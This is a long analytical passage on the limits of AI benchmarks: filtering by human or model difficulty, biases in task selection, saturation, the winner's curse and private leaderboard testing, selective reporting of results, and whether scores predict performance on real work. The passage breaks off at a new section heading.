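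A score of 3 means the same thing for both test-takers only if the test has measurement invariance, meaning that the chance of a right answer depends on a test-taker's ability and not on their group. An item that violates this has differential item functioning, which means that two groups of equal ability get it right at different rates. For example, an arithmetic question about baseball averages may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for pupils equally good at arithmetic who have.

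Psychologists look for such items by matching test-takers on their total score and comparing success rates item by item. This works if most of the test is fair, so that equal totals mean roughly equal ability. In the table, four of the five items strongly favor one side, and the totals match only because the items happen to balance. Without the map question, the model would lead 3 to 2. To compare people and models this way, a researcher would first need a set of items known to work the same way for both, which are hard to identify.

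The general factor found across benchmarks doesn't solve this problem, because it only describes how models compare with one another. Models could form a perfect Guttman scale, in which every model that solves a hard item also solves all the easier ones, even if the order of difficulty for models differed from the order for people. Success on an item would then carry over to items that are easier for models, but not to those that are easier for people.

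### Problems that are hard for a solver program

Logic puzzles allow a cleaner comparison because a program can measure how much work each one takes. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) used puzzles that list conditions on true-or-false variables and ask whether any choice of values satisfies them all. Programs called solvers search for an answer and count the dead ends they run into. Verma tested whether the puzzles that are hard for solvers are also hard for language models.

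Verma built two families of unsatisfiable formulas, called ladder and expander formulas after the networks they are based on. They look similar, with almost the same number of conditions per variable, but at about 60 variables the solver typically hit 117 dead ends on a ladder formula and 5,550 on an expander formula. A third family, random unsatisfiable formulas, was even easier for the solver. Verma then asked three language models whether smaller formulas from each family were satisfiable.

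| Formulas | For the solver | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unsatisfiable | Easiest | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Ladder | Easy | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander | Hard | 18% | 53% | 30% |

Llama 3.3 and Mistral did better on the ladder formulas, as the solver would, but Llama 4 did much worse. Across all three models the difference was 1.7 points, well within what chance could produce. Superficial changes sometimes had a far larger effect. On another family of formulas, Llama 3.3's score fell from 100% to 7% when Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the conditions, which doesn't change the logic.

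The study is weak evidence about today's best models. None of the three models tested is a frontier model, and nearly all their scores on unsatisfiable formulas are below the 50% expected from random guessing. The two Llama models got at least 92% of the satisfiable formulas right, so they seem to have leaned toward answering "satisfiable" regardless of the formula. The formulas also had only 12 to 30 variables, and at those sizes the solver's own gap between the two families was threefold to tenfold, compared with fiftyfold at 60 variables. The study is good evidence for Verma's more modest conclusion that difficulty depends on both the problem and the solver, and that anyone applying it to a new kind of test-taker has to check first that it carries over.

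### Keeping what is hard for people

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, chosen to be hard for people. Its builders kept a question if two experts in the field got it right and at most one of three skilled people from other fields did. Those outsiders typically had a doctorate or were working toward one, could search the web, and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

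Requiring experts to agree removes many faulty questions, which is an advantage over filters that rely on models' failures. The rule about outsiders selects for knowledge that few people have. With four options, three outsiders guessing at random will let a question through 84% of the time, so almost any question whose answer they can't work out or look up has a good chance of staying.

Such knowledge is rare in people mainly because it takes years to acquire. A language model has trained on far more scientific text than anyone could read, so acquiring this knowledge may be a much smaller obstacle for it. The forum post *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading* gives protein folding as an extreme example of a task that AI handles well but people find very hard. According to the post, readers may overestimate progress when a task looks difficult only because people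 struggle with it, and underestimate progress when a task looks simple.

Both errors can happen with one and the same model. Take 1,000 tasks, 800 of them easy for people and 200 hard, and a model with these results:

| Tasks | Model solves | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 640 | 160 |
| Hard for people | 140 | 60 |

The model solves 780 of the 1,000 tasks, or 78%. It scores 70% on a benchmark of the hard tasks. A person with that score could probably do all the easy ones, and a reader who assumes the same of the model will estimate its overall success rate at 94%. Now suppose somebody builds a benchmark from the 160 easy tasks that the model fails. The model scores zero, and a reader who takes that as its success rate on easy tasks in general will estimate its overall rate at 14%.

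### Keeping what is easy for people

The ARC-AGI tests, published by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, use tasks that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans". In the first two versions, a test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

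How easy the ARC-AGI tasks are for humans depends on the selection rule, which has changed between versions. Two people tried the private tasks of the first version, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For the second version, two to ten people tried each task, and at least two had to solve it. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a similar rule for the games. Ten people tried each one, and at least two had to complete it. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of the ten people as a group but not necessarily of any one of them. A game that each player has only a 20% chance of completing would still pass the rule 62% of the time. Many of the games were easier than that, and six or more people solved them.

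Selection based on what AI can do happens early, when the foundation chooses what to test. It wants to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, and makes a new version when models catch up with the old one. The paper describes no rule that dropped individual games because a particular model could play them, though it does require that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. A test aimed at this gap can be good at detecting weaknesses, but a low score on it is a poor estimate of how many easy tasks a model can do.

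The scoring rule for the games lowers the scores further. It divides a human baseline by the number of moves the model needed and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many moves gets 25% of the credit. The baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed the level, which leaves out those who never finished. In a game of five levels, a model that completed only the first would score 6.7% if it matched the baseline, but 0.3% if it needed five times as many moves. The best score at launch was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6, which could mean that it failed nearly everything or that it completed some early levels with many more moves than the baseline.

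ARC Prize's *Results* shows how fast that changed, and how little the first two versions revealed about the third.

| Model | Listed (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
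| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score the same on the first version and nearly the same on the second, but differ by 70 points on the third. All three versions contain tasks that ordinary people can solve without training, so success doesn't always carry over even from one test that is easy for people to another.

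Part of these differences may come from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the most capable GPT-6 model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. With a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with the 0.5% at launch, and it is still a very large rise in less than six months. A model that is able to work out an easy task can therefore still fail it because it can't retain what it has already worked out.

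### Humanity's First Exam

Google published Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 to find out how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues started from model failures that people had shared widely on social media, sorted them by basic skill, such as counting objects or following a simple rule, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a frontier model's failure on it had to look absurd.

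At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries. This is a lenient filter. If every model has a 98% chance of answering correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, at least one of the 20 answers will still be wrong for about a third of such questions. A question could also qualify because only the weakest model had trouble with it. This helps explain why scores were high from the start, unlike those on Humanity's Last Exam, which had a much stricter filter.

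Each question that passed has three variants that change such things as the wording or layout but keep the same logic, which makes 136 families of four, or 544 questions. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, lists stricter scores of 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

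GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were concentrated in a small number of families. It got 97.8% of individual answers right. If its errors were independent and spread evenly, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. This suggests particular weaknesses more than a general tendency to make mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and found that extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with errors on text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects another 23%. Questions with images are 58% of the exam, so on these figures an image question produced at least about twice as many errors as a text question. The 86% is therefore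 less of a concern for someone who uses a model only for text than for someone who wants it to read floor plans.

The exam is fairly good evidence that the best models have broad everyday competence. All five solved every family at least once, so none of these tasks was beyond them. Faisal reports that people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the models' 96% to 98%, even though a seed question was kept only if at least three of four human raters got it right. The questions were also chosen because they had caused trouble, so the models should do better on easy questions in general.

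It is also evidence against treating a model like a person with the same exam results. Claude Fable 5.2 nearly matches the top score on ARC-AGI-3, but gives at least one wrong answer in more than a quarter of these families. Rojas points out that small error rates add up when a task has many steps. At 97% per step, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, a model would fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps. Since the errors cluster, the real pattern is probably more uneven, with some long tasks going smoothly and some short ones failing repeatedly at the same point.

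### Passing the bar exam

The strongest claims about this difference concern professional exams. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) that a student who does well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. For a model, they write, the exam measures "only performance on the test itself", not whether the model can counsel a nervous client or use judgment in ambiguous situations.

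The first half of the argument holds up well without their further claim that language models have no understanding. A bar exam doesn't test whether candidates can read a site plan, remember a conversation from the morning or notice that a page is missing, and it doesn't need to, because nearly every law graduate can. A model might know the law on property boundaries perfectly but misread the boundary on the plan, and Humanity's First Exam suggests that this kind of mistake is realistic. Even a valid measure of legal knowledge would therefore justify less confidence in a model than in a graduate.

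But "only performance on the test itself" goes too far, because across models in general, scores on one benchmark predict scores on another quite well. Riemer and Peter compare a model that passes exams to a calculator, which nobody credits with understanding mathematics. However, a calculator's skill at arithmetic comes with no other skills, whereas a model that passes the bar exam can usually also summarize a contract, write code and explain a joke. An exam result is still evidence of a model's other abilities, though weaker evidence than it would be for a person.

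Gaps on easy items have also been closing. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions. When the best model had scored 81.9%, the benchmark's website stated that these people outperformed every tested model, but it has since crossed that statement out. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to nearly 100% within six months, or to 63% under the stricter conditions. Each closed gap makes testing a model more like testing a person, because an examiner can leave out the easy things once the model can do nearly all of them.

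One objection is that developers may be closing the well-known gaps one at a time. The foundation behind ARC-AGI believes something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, with the first two versions of the test. As evidence, it notes that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' standard number code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code. For the third version, the foundation kept most of the games private and made them different from the public ones, which makes narrow preparation harder but doesn't rule it out.

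People keep finding new gaps, but that alone proves little, since they are searching for them and Google is offering prizes for more. The severity of the failures is more informative. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on a new test of things people can do without training. In November, the best five models each scored at least 96% on a single try at a new set of easy questions built from models' failures. The two tests are too different to compare exactly, but the remaining gaps do seem to be getting smaller and more concentrated in vision. Inferring success on easy questions from success on hard ones is now much safer for text than it was a year ago, provided the model is at the top of these tables. The inference is still not safe at all for Inkling 2 Small, which scored 96.5% on one easy test and 2.6% on another.

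## Which tasks become benchmarks, and which results get reported?

People decide which kinds of task to test before they choose individual questions. After the test, they decide which scores to publish. Both decisions can change what a model's published scores seem to show without changing what the model can do.

### What makes a task suitable for a benchmark

Benchmark builders prefer short, well-specified tasks that are cheap to run, can be checked automatically, and that current models solve only some of the time. These preferences are sensible, since few people would use a benchmark that took a month to run or needed a panel of judges. But tasks with these properties may be easier or harder for models than other tasks in the same field.

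Short tasks usually make models look better, because errors accumulate over the steps of a long task unless the model notices and repairs them.

A preference for cheap tasks can bias scores in either direction. Excluding work that needs a laboratory, a client or months of follow-up probably raises scores, but benchmark builders also save money by limiting how much computing a model may use, which lowers them. Builders also reuse old data to save money. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. The review covers about 110 publications, all chosen because they criticize benchmarks, so it is more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how common they are.

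Good specification spares the model the work of finding out what somebody actually wants, so it tends to raise scores too.

Whether a task can be checked automatically probably has the largest effect, because developers can train models with the same kind of check. For example, they can use a program that tests code to reward a model for writing working code. Models therefore tend to improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to benchmark.

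Suppose 40% of the tasks in some profession have checkable answers, and a model succeeds at 95% of those and 50% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 68%, but a benchmark of checkable tasks shows 95%. In general,

overstatement = (1 − c)(a − b)

where c is the share of checkable tasks, a is the success rate on them and b is the success rate on the others. Here it is 0.6 × 45, or 27 points. If the previous year's model managed 55% and 40%, its overall rate was 46%. The benchmark then shows a gain of 40 points in a year when the real gain across the profession was 22. The bias would be in the other direction for a skill at which models do better on the uncheckable part, such as writing a tactful letter.

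Choosing tasks that models sometimes solve mainly exaggerates change. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, every current model solves 600, no model solves another 200, and only some models solve the remaining 200, which become the benchmark. If an old model solves 100 of those 200 and a new one solves 180, the score rises from 50% to 90%, while success across all 1,000 tasks rises from 70% to 78%. The benchmark understates the old model's ability, overstates the new one's, and makes the improvement look five times as large as it is across all the tasks.

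### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

A recent physics benchmark avoids the last of these preferences but not the others. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished research problems whose answers are easy to verify and hard to guess. They collected 50 and did not reject any for being solvable by an AI agent. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but specialists in neighboring fields would need considerably longer.

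Most contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem takes a published result about a black string (a stretched-out relative of a black hole) in five dimensions and asks for the equivalent in four. Working this out took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas instead.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
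|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent ran only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. But GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, which is strong evidence that it can carry out a well-posed calculation in almost any specialty of theoretical physics, at an average cost of $2.33. If the problems were a random sample of such calculations, its success rate would lie between about 89% and nearly 100%. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

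The problems are not a random sample of physics research. The organizers advised contributors to publish important results rather than submit them as problems, so most of the problems extend a known result by known methods. The collection includes seven problems from quantum field theory and two from particle physics. This imbalance arose partly because of whom the organizers knew and partly because some fields offer more hard calculations with checkable answers.

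Automatic grading also narrowed some of the questions. One expert originally asked for the rate at which fast and slow axions (hypothetical particles) turn into photons in a solid. The team added values for the particle and the material and graded only two numbers, both for slow axions. In ordinary research, a physicist would have to decide which cases and values were worth calculating.

The one problem that no agent solved was among the least well specified. The agent sees a curve and must find a differential equation that produces it, and the intended solution requires a loose reading of the question. A single failure proves little, but it is what we would expect if clear questions had helped the agents on the other problems.

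Even when a task has a checkable answer, the reference answer can be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as errors, then found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right. Similarly, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that when experts regraded leading physics benchmarks, they found broken evaluations, and the models' scores rose close to the maximum. Such grading errors make models look worse, so they work in the opposite direction to the biases that come from choosing convenient tasks.

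Calculation comes late in a research project, after physicists have constructed a theory, asked a worthwhile question about it, and turned that question into something they can calculate. Chandra and colleagues write that current agents have poor taste in problems and are not good at replacing an intractable problem with a simpler, equally interesting one. They base this on experience and conversations, and admit that they cannot quantify it. The 98% score is no evidence for or against their claim, because every problem was already in a form that could be calculated.

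### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. Their main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They write that most evaluations of self-improvement use easily verifiable tasks. But in their own first open-ended tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote.

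A gap of this kind is likely, because developers can train models with automatic checks. Showing that the gap is growing is harder, because it would take at least two measurements of open-ended work on the same scale, and Kapoor and colleagues had only their first results. The two kinds of test are also scored differently. A benchmark score is the share of correct answers, whereas a reviewer decides whether a paper is good enough, so agents' papers could improve a lot before reviewers accepted any.

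### How benchmarks age

A successful benchmark eventually stops separating the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable for some other reason, such as a weakness they all share, the benchmark has only stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again. Saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice.

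Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the two scores are equal, S is 1. The study counts a benchmark as highly saturated if S is at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this rule, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated.

That count depends heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. A 10,000-question test on which the top models score around 90% then counts as highly saturated if the best and fifth-best models are within 2.5 points of each other. With the usual standard error, the limit would be 0.25 points. When the team used the full number of questions instead, the benchmarks' order changed little (a rank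 correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29.

Some of the study's other findings need similar care:

- Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly built in, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap.
- Saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (55%) than among those under two years old (43%), but the trend was not statistically significant.
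- Private test questions made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks had them.

The selection rules probably also excluded some saturated benchmarks. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, and every benchmark needed a reasonably current leaderboard. Developers tend to stop reporting a test once models have solved it, so the benchmarks that saturated fastest may never have qualified. Saturation status also goes out of date quickly. Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had not saturated, but several models now score 98.5% on its first version.

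Some benchmarks stay in use after they have stopped being informative. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce offensive text, could no longer separate several versions of GPT by 2023, yet safety researchers still used it widely after 2024. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test.

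Retiring benchmarks solves that problem but makes averages misleading. If models gained 20 points a year on every benchmark, and builders replaced each one that reached 90% with a new one on which models scored 10%, models would go from 10% to 90% on each benchmark in four years. Yet if the replacements were spread evenly over time, the average across the benchmarks in use would stay near 50%. Scales such as Epoch's capabilities index avoid this by linking old and new benchmarks through models tested on both.

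Attention may also be selective, if Epoch's author is right that people notice benchmarks on which the top models do badly. The lowest of ten random values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. So if a model averages 60% on ten new benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 15 points, its worst score will typically be about 37%. Someone who heard only about that benchmark would badly underestimate the model.

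### Does averaging many benchmarks help?

Averaging removes the quirks of individual benchmarks, but only as far as those quirks are unrelated. Twenty benchmarks with unrelated errors have an average error about 4.5 times smaller than that of one. In practice, benchmarks often share formats, sources or even questions. Jiang and colleagues note that many large collections combine several earlier benchmarks. If the errors of n equally noisy benchmarks correlate at ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

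n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.30, that is 3. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind could never raise it above 3.3.

Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the benchmarks share. If all twenty consist of checkable tasks from the profession in the earlier example, their average will still overstate the model's success there by 27 points. The bias matters less for rankings, because the order stays the same if every model's score rises equally. But the order can change if one developer has trained much harder on checkable tasks than another.

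### The winner's curse

Developers often finish a project with several candidate versions of a model. If they test them all and publish only the best score, that score will usually overstate the version's ability, even if they measured every version honestly. This is the winner's curse, a form of regression to the mean. It happens because the version with the best score is likely to have got there partly by luck.

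The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all n versions are equally good and their measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve. On average, the best score then exceeds the true level by

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

standard errors, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, Φ is the share of the curve below x, and the integral runs over all values of x. For ten versions it is 1.54. The last column of the table applies this to a 200-question benchmark on which every version's true level is 50%, so the standard error is 3.5 points.

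| Equally good versions tested | Excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.9 |

Versions tested on the same questions share some of their measurement error, which reduces the effect. If their errors correlate at 0.50, the best score of ten exceeds that version's true level by 1.09 standard errors. When the versions also differ in real ability, part of the winner's lead over the average version is real. If real differences and measurement errors are equally large, half of that lead will disappear on a retest.

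The same problem arises when someone combines several models and counts a question as solved if any of them got it right. Five models guessing at random would "solve" 76% of four-option questions this way. But one run of one model can understate what a user could achieve by sending each question to the model best suited to it. A fair estimate uses one set of runs to decide which model should handle which kind of question, and scores those choices on fresh runs.

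### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that turns visitors' votes into model ratings. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed data on 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models, and found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the lead-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic labs in that period.

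They then tried it themselves by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about ±20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

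If those margins are ordinary 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and luck alone would raise the top score among 27 equally good versions by about 22 points. The paper's simulations show larger gains. The main text reports about 50 points for 20 versions, where luck with that standard error would give only about 20, and a summary box reports about 100 points for 10 versions. But the simulated versions also differed in true quality, so some of the gain came from finding a better version.

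LMArena, now called Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It welcomed some of the recommendations but kept private testing. It planned to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions before release, and to mark retired models clearly. It also argued that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly".

New votes dilute the effect of luck on the chosen version's rating, as long as that version stays on the leaderboard and keeps collecting them. If it has 2,000 votes from before the choice and 18,000 from afterwards, only a tenth of the inflation due to luck remains. But under the earlier rule, a model could appear on the leaderboard after 2,000 votes counted from the start of testing. Its rating on launch day, when most people were looking, could therefore be based entirely on the votes that had led the developer to choose it. Opening private testing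 to everyone makes the competition fairer but still leaves launch ratings too high.

New votes also can't remove the advantage of a version that was chosen or trained for Arena, which may be truly better there but no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the team trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

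The controversy did not hurt the leaderboard's business. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the leaderboard's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. A company that earns money from the developers it ranks has a reason to keep them satisfied, though this incentive alone does not show that it favors anyone.

### Successes without a denominator

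Developers can also choose which benchmarks to announce. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival on average, but its lead varies from one benchmark to another with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer runs 40 benchmarks and announces the 15 best results, the model will appear to lead by about 5 points. Retesting on those 15 would not correct this, because the model really is better on them. A high score can also matter enough to a developer to justify considerable effort. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI.

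A list of successes is much more informative with the number of attempts beside it. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%. Counting only full solutions, which made up 63% of the 372, lowers the rate to about 6%. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. That figure could also be accurate if the earlier problems were easier, but a reader who applied it to the 372 results would have guessed that the model had attempted only about 830 problems.

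Solving even 6% of a large set of open problems is extraordinary, but the rate could have been much higher or lower if OpenAI had chosen different problems to try.

### A list that doesn't depend on the results

One remedy is to choose problems without regard to how well AI does on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* asks contributors how notable a solution would be and how many mathematicians have seriously tried to find one, and it does not select problems for being hard for AI.

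djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, went further and ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, some by AI alone and others by people with heavy AI assistance. Among them was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's internal Claude models in November. The 32 exceed the total for 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

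This is better evidence of a sudden change than a list of impressive solutions, because it also counts the problems that remain unsolved. The ranking needs to exclude papers written after a problem was solved, since a famous proof brings its problem many new mentions. Comparisons with human mathematicians also need care, because open problems are those that people have already failed to solve. Any list of them is therefore filtered against people, much as some benchmarks are filtered against models. Mathematics is also among the easiest fields to check, so the 32 are weak evidence about work that is harder to check.

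A fixed list can also test claims about the kind of problem AI solves, such as some people's suspicion that it is mainly good at finding counterexamples (single cases that show a general statement to be false). That impression could easily come from selective attention, since counterexamples are often short and simple to verify. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The share was also about a fifth in OpenAI's October release (78 of 372), though the two counts probably overlap.

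## Do benchmark scores predict performance on real work?

Few benchmark studies compare scores with an outcome outside the benchmark. Those that do suggest that scores rank models fairly well on closely related work, but that a high score can greatly overstate how much of that work a model will do acceptably.

### What a study of predictive validity needs

To test whether a coding benchmark predicts useful coding, a researcher needs a criterion to compare the scores against, such as the share of a model's changes that a software project would accept. The criterion has to be independent of the benchmark. If the people judging the work know the models' scores, they may favor the high scorers. If the criterion is a second benchmark with similar tasks and the same kind of grading, the two benchmarks may agree because they share the same faults.

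The criterion also has to be reliable, because noise in it weakens the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the criterion)

A benchmark that correlates at 0.80 with the true quality of models' work would correlate at only 0.57 with ratings of that work that have a reliability of 0.50.

The number of models matters more than the number of judgments. A study with 10,000 judgments of four models has precise results for each model, but its correlation is calculated from only four points. The table shows ordinary 95% intervals for the true correlation when the observed correlation is 0.70.

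| Models in the study | True correlation could be |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.80 to 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

These intervals treat the models as independent of one another, which several sizes or retrained versions of the same model are not.

Finally, the study has to state how much the models vary in ability, so that readers can allow for range restriction. The main obstacle to including weaker models is usually the cost of having people judge their work.

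### How often benchmark builders check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. Just over half (53.4%) came with some evidence that the benchmark measures what its builders intended, though the builders' own suggestion that their design captured what users want could count as evidence. Only 31.2% came with a comparison to a more realistic setting, the closest category to a study with an outside criterion, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. To compare results, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

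The share with a proper study of predictive validity is therefore probably well below a third. The percentages are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also covers only conference papers through 2024, so it misses recent benchmarks from companies.

Without such studies, people tend to choose a benchmark by its label. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its links to other abilities and tasks. Researchers should therefore set out those links before building a test, then check whether the scores fit them.

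*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested whether benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same concept rank models similarly. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems. Among the rest, safety benchmarks for the same concept often disagreed. For bias and refusal (declining harmful requests), many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative.

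Capability benchmarks agreed much better, but knowledge and reasoning benchmarks correlated about as well with each other as with benchmarks of their own kind. This could be partly because the analysis mixed small and large models, with open models ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and did not adjust for general ability.

In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks also agreed more closely if both used an AI model as the judge. This predicted agreement better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. BBQ's label as a social bias benchmark seems wrong, because its accuracy score tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell,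 and a model could miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

### Four chat models from one family

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) was an early study to test benchmarks against an outside criterion. It compared scores on 160 benchmarks with people's opinions of four chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family. More than 2,000 people compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5, across some 13,000 prompts and conversations. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences. The human data were excellent, but the study included too few models.

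The four Llama 2 models had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters and otherwise differed very little. If larger models do better on a benchmark and people also prefer larger models, the two rankings will match perfectly, whatever the benchmark is about. Benchmarks on nutrition and on sorting words were among the best predictors of people's preferences. The study has 8,800 correlations between 160 benchmarks and 55 categories of human rating, but many of them largely reflect the fact that the bigger models were better. Two random rankings of four models would also match perfectly one time in 24.

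The paper also reports that three dimensions underlie the correlations. Four models can never yield more than three, because the average and any three scores determine the fourth. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small sample. Their results support using cheap benchmarks to compare different sizes of the same model, but provide almost no evidence about equally large models from different developers.

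### Ten models and 43 occupations

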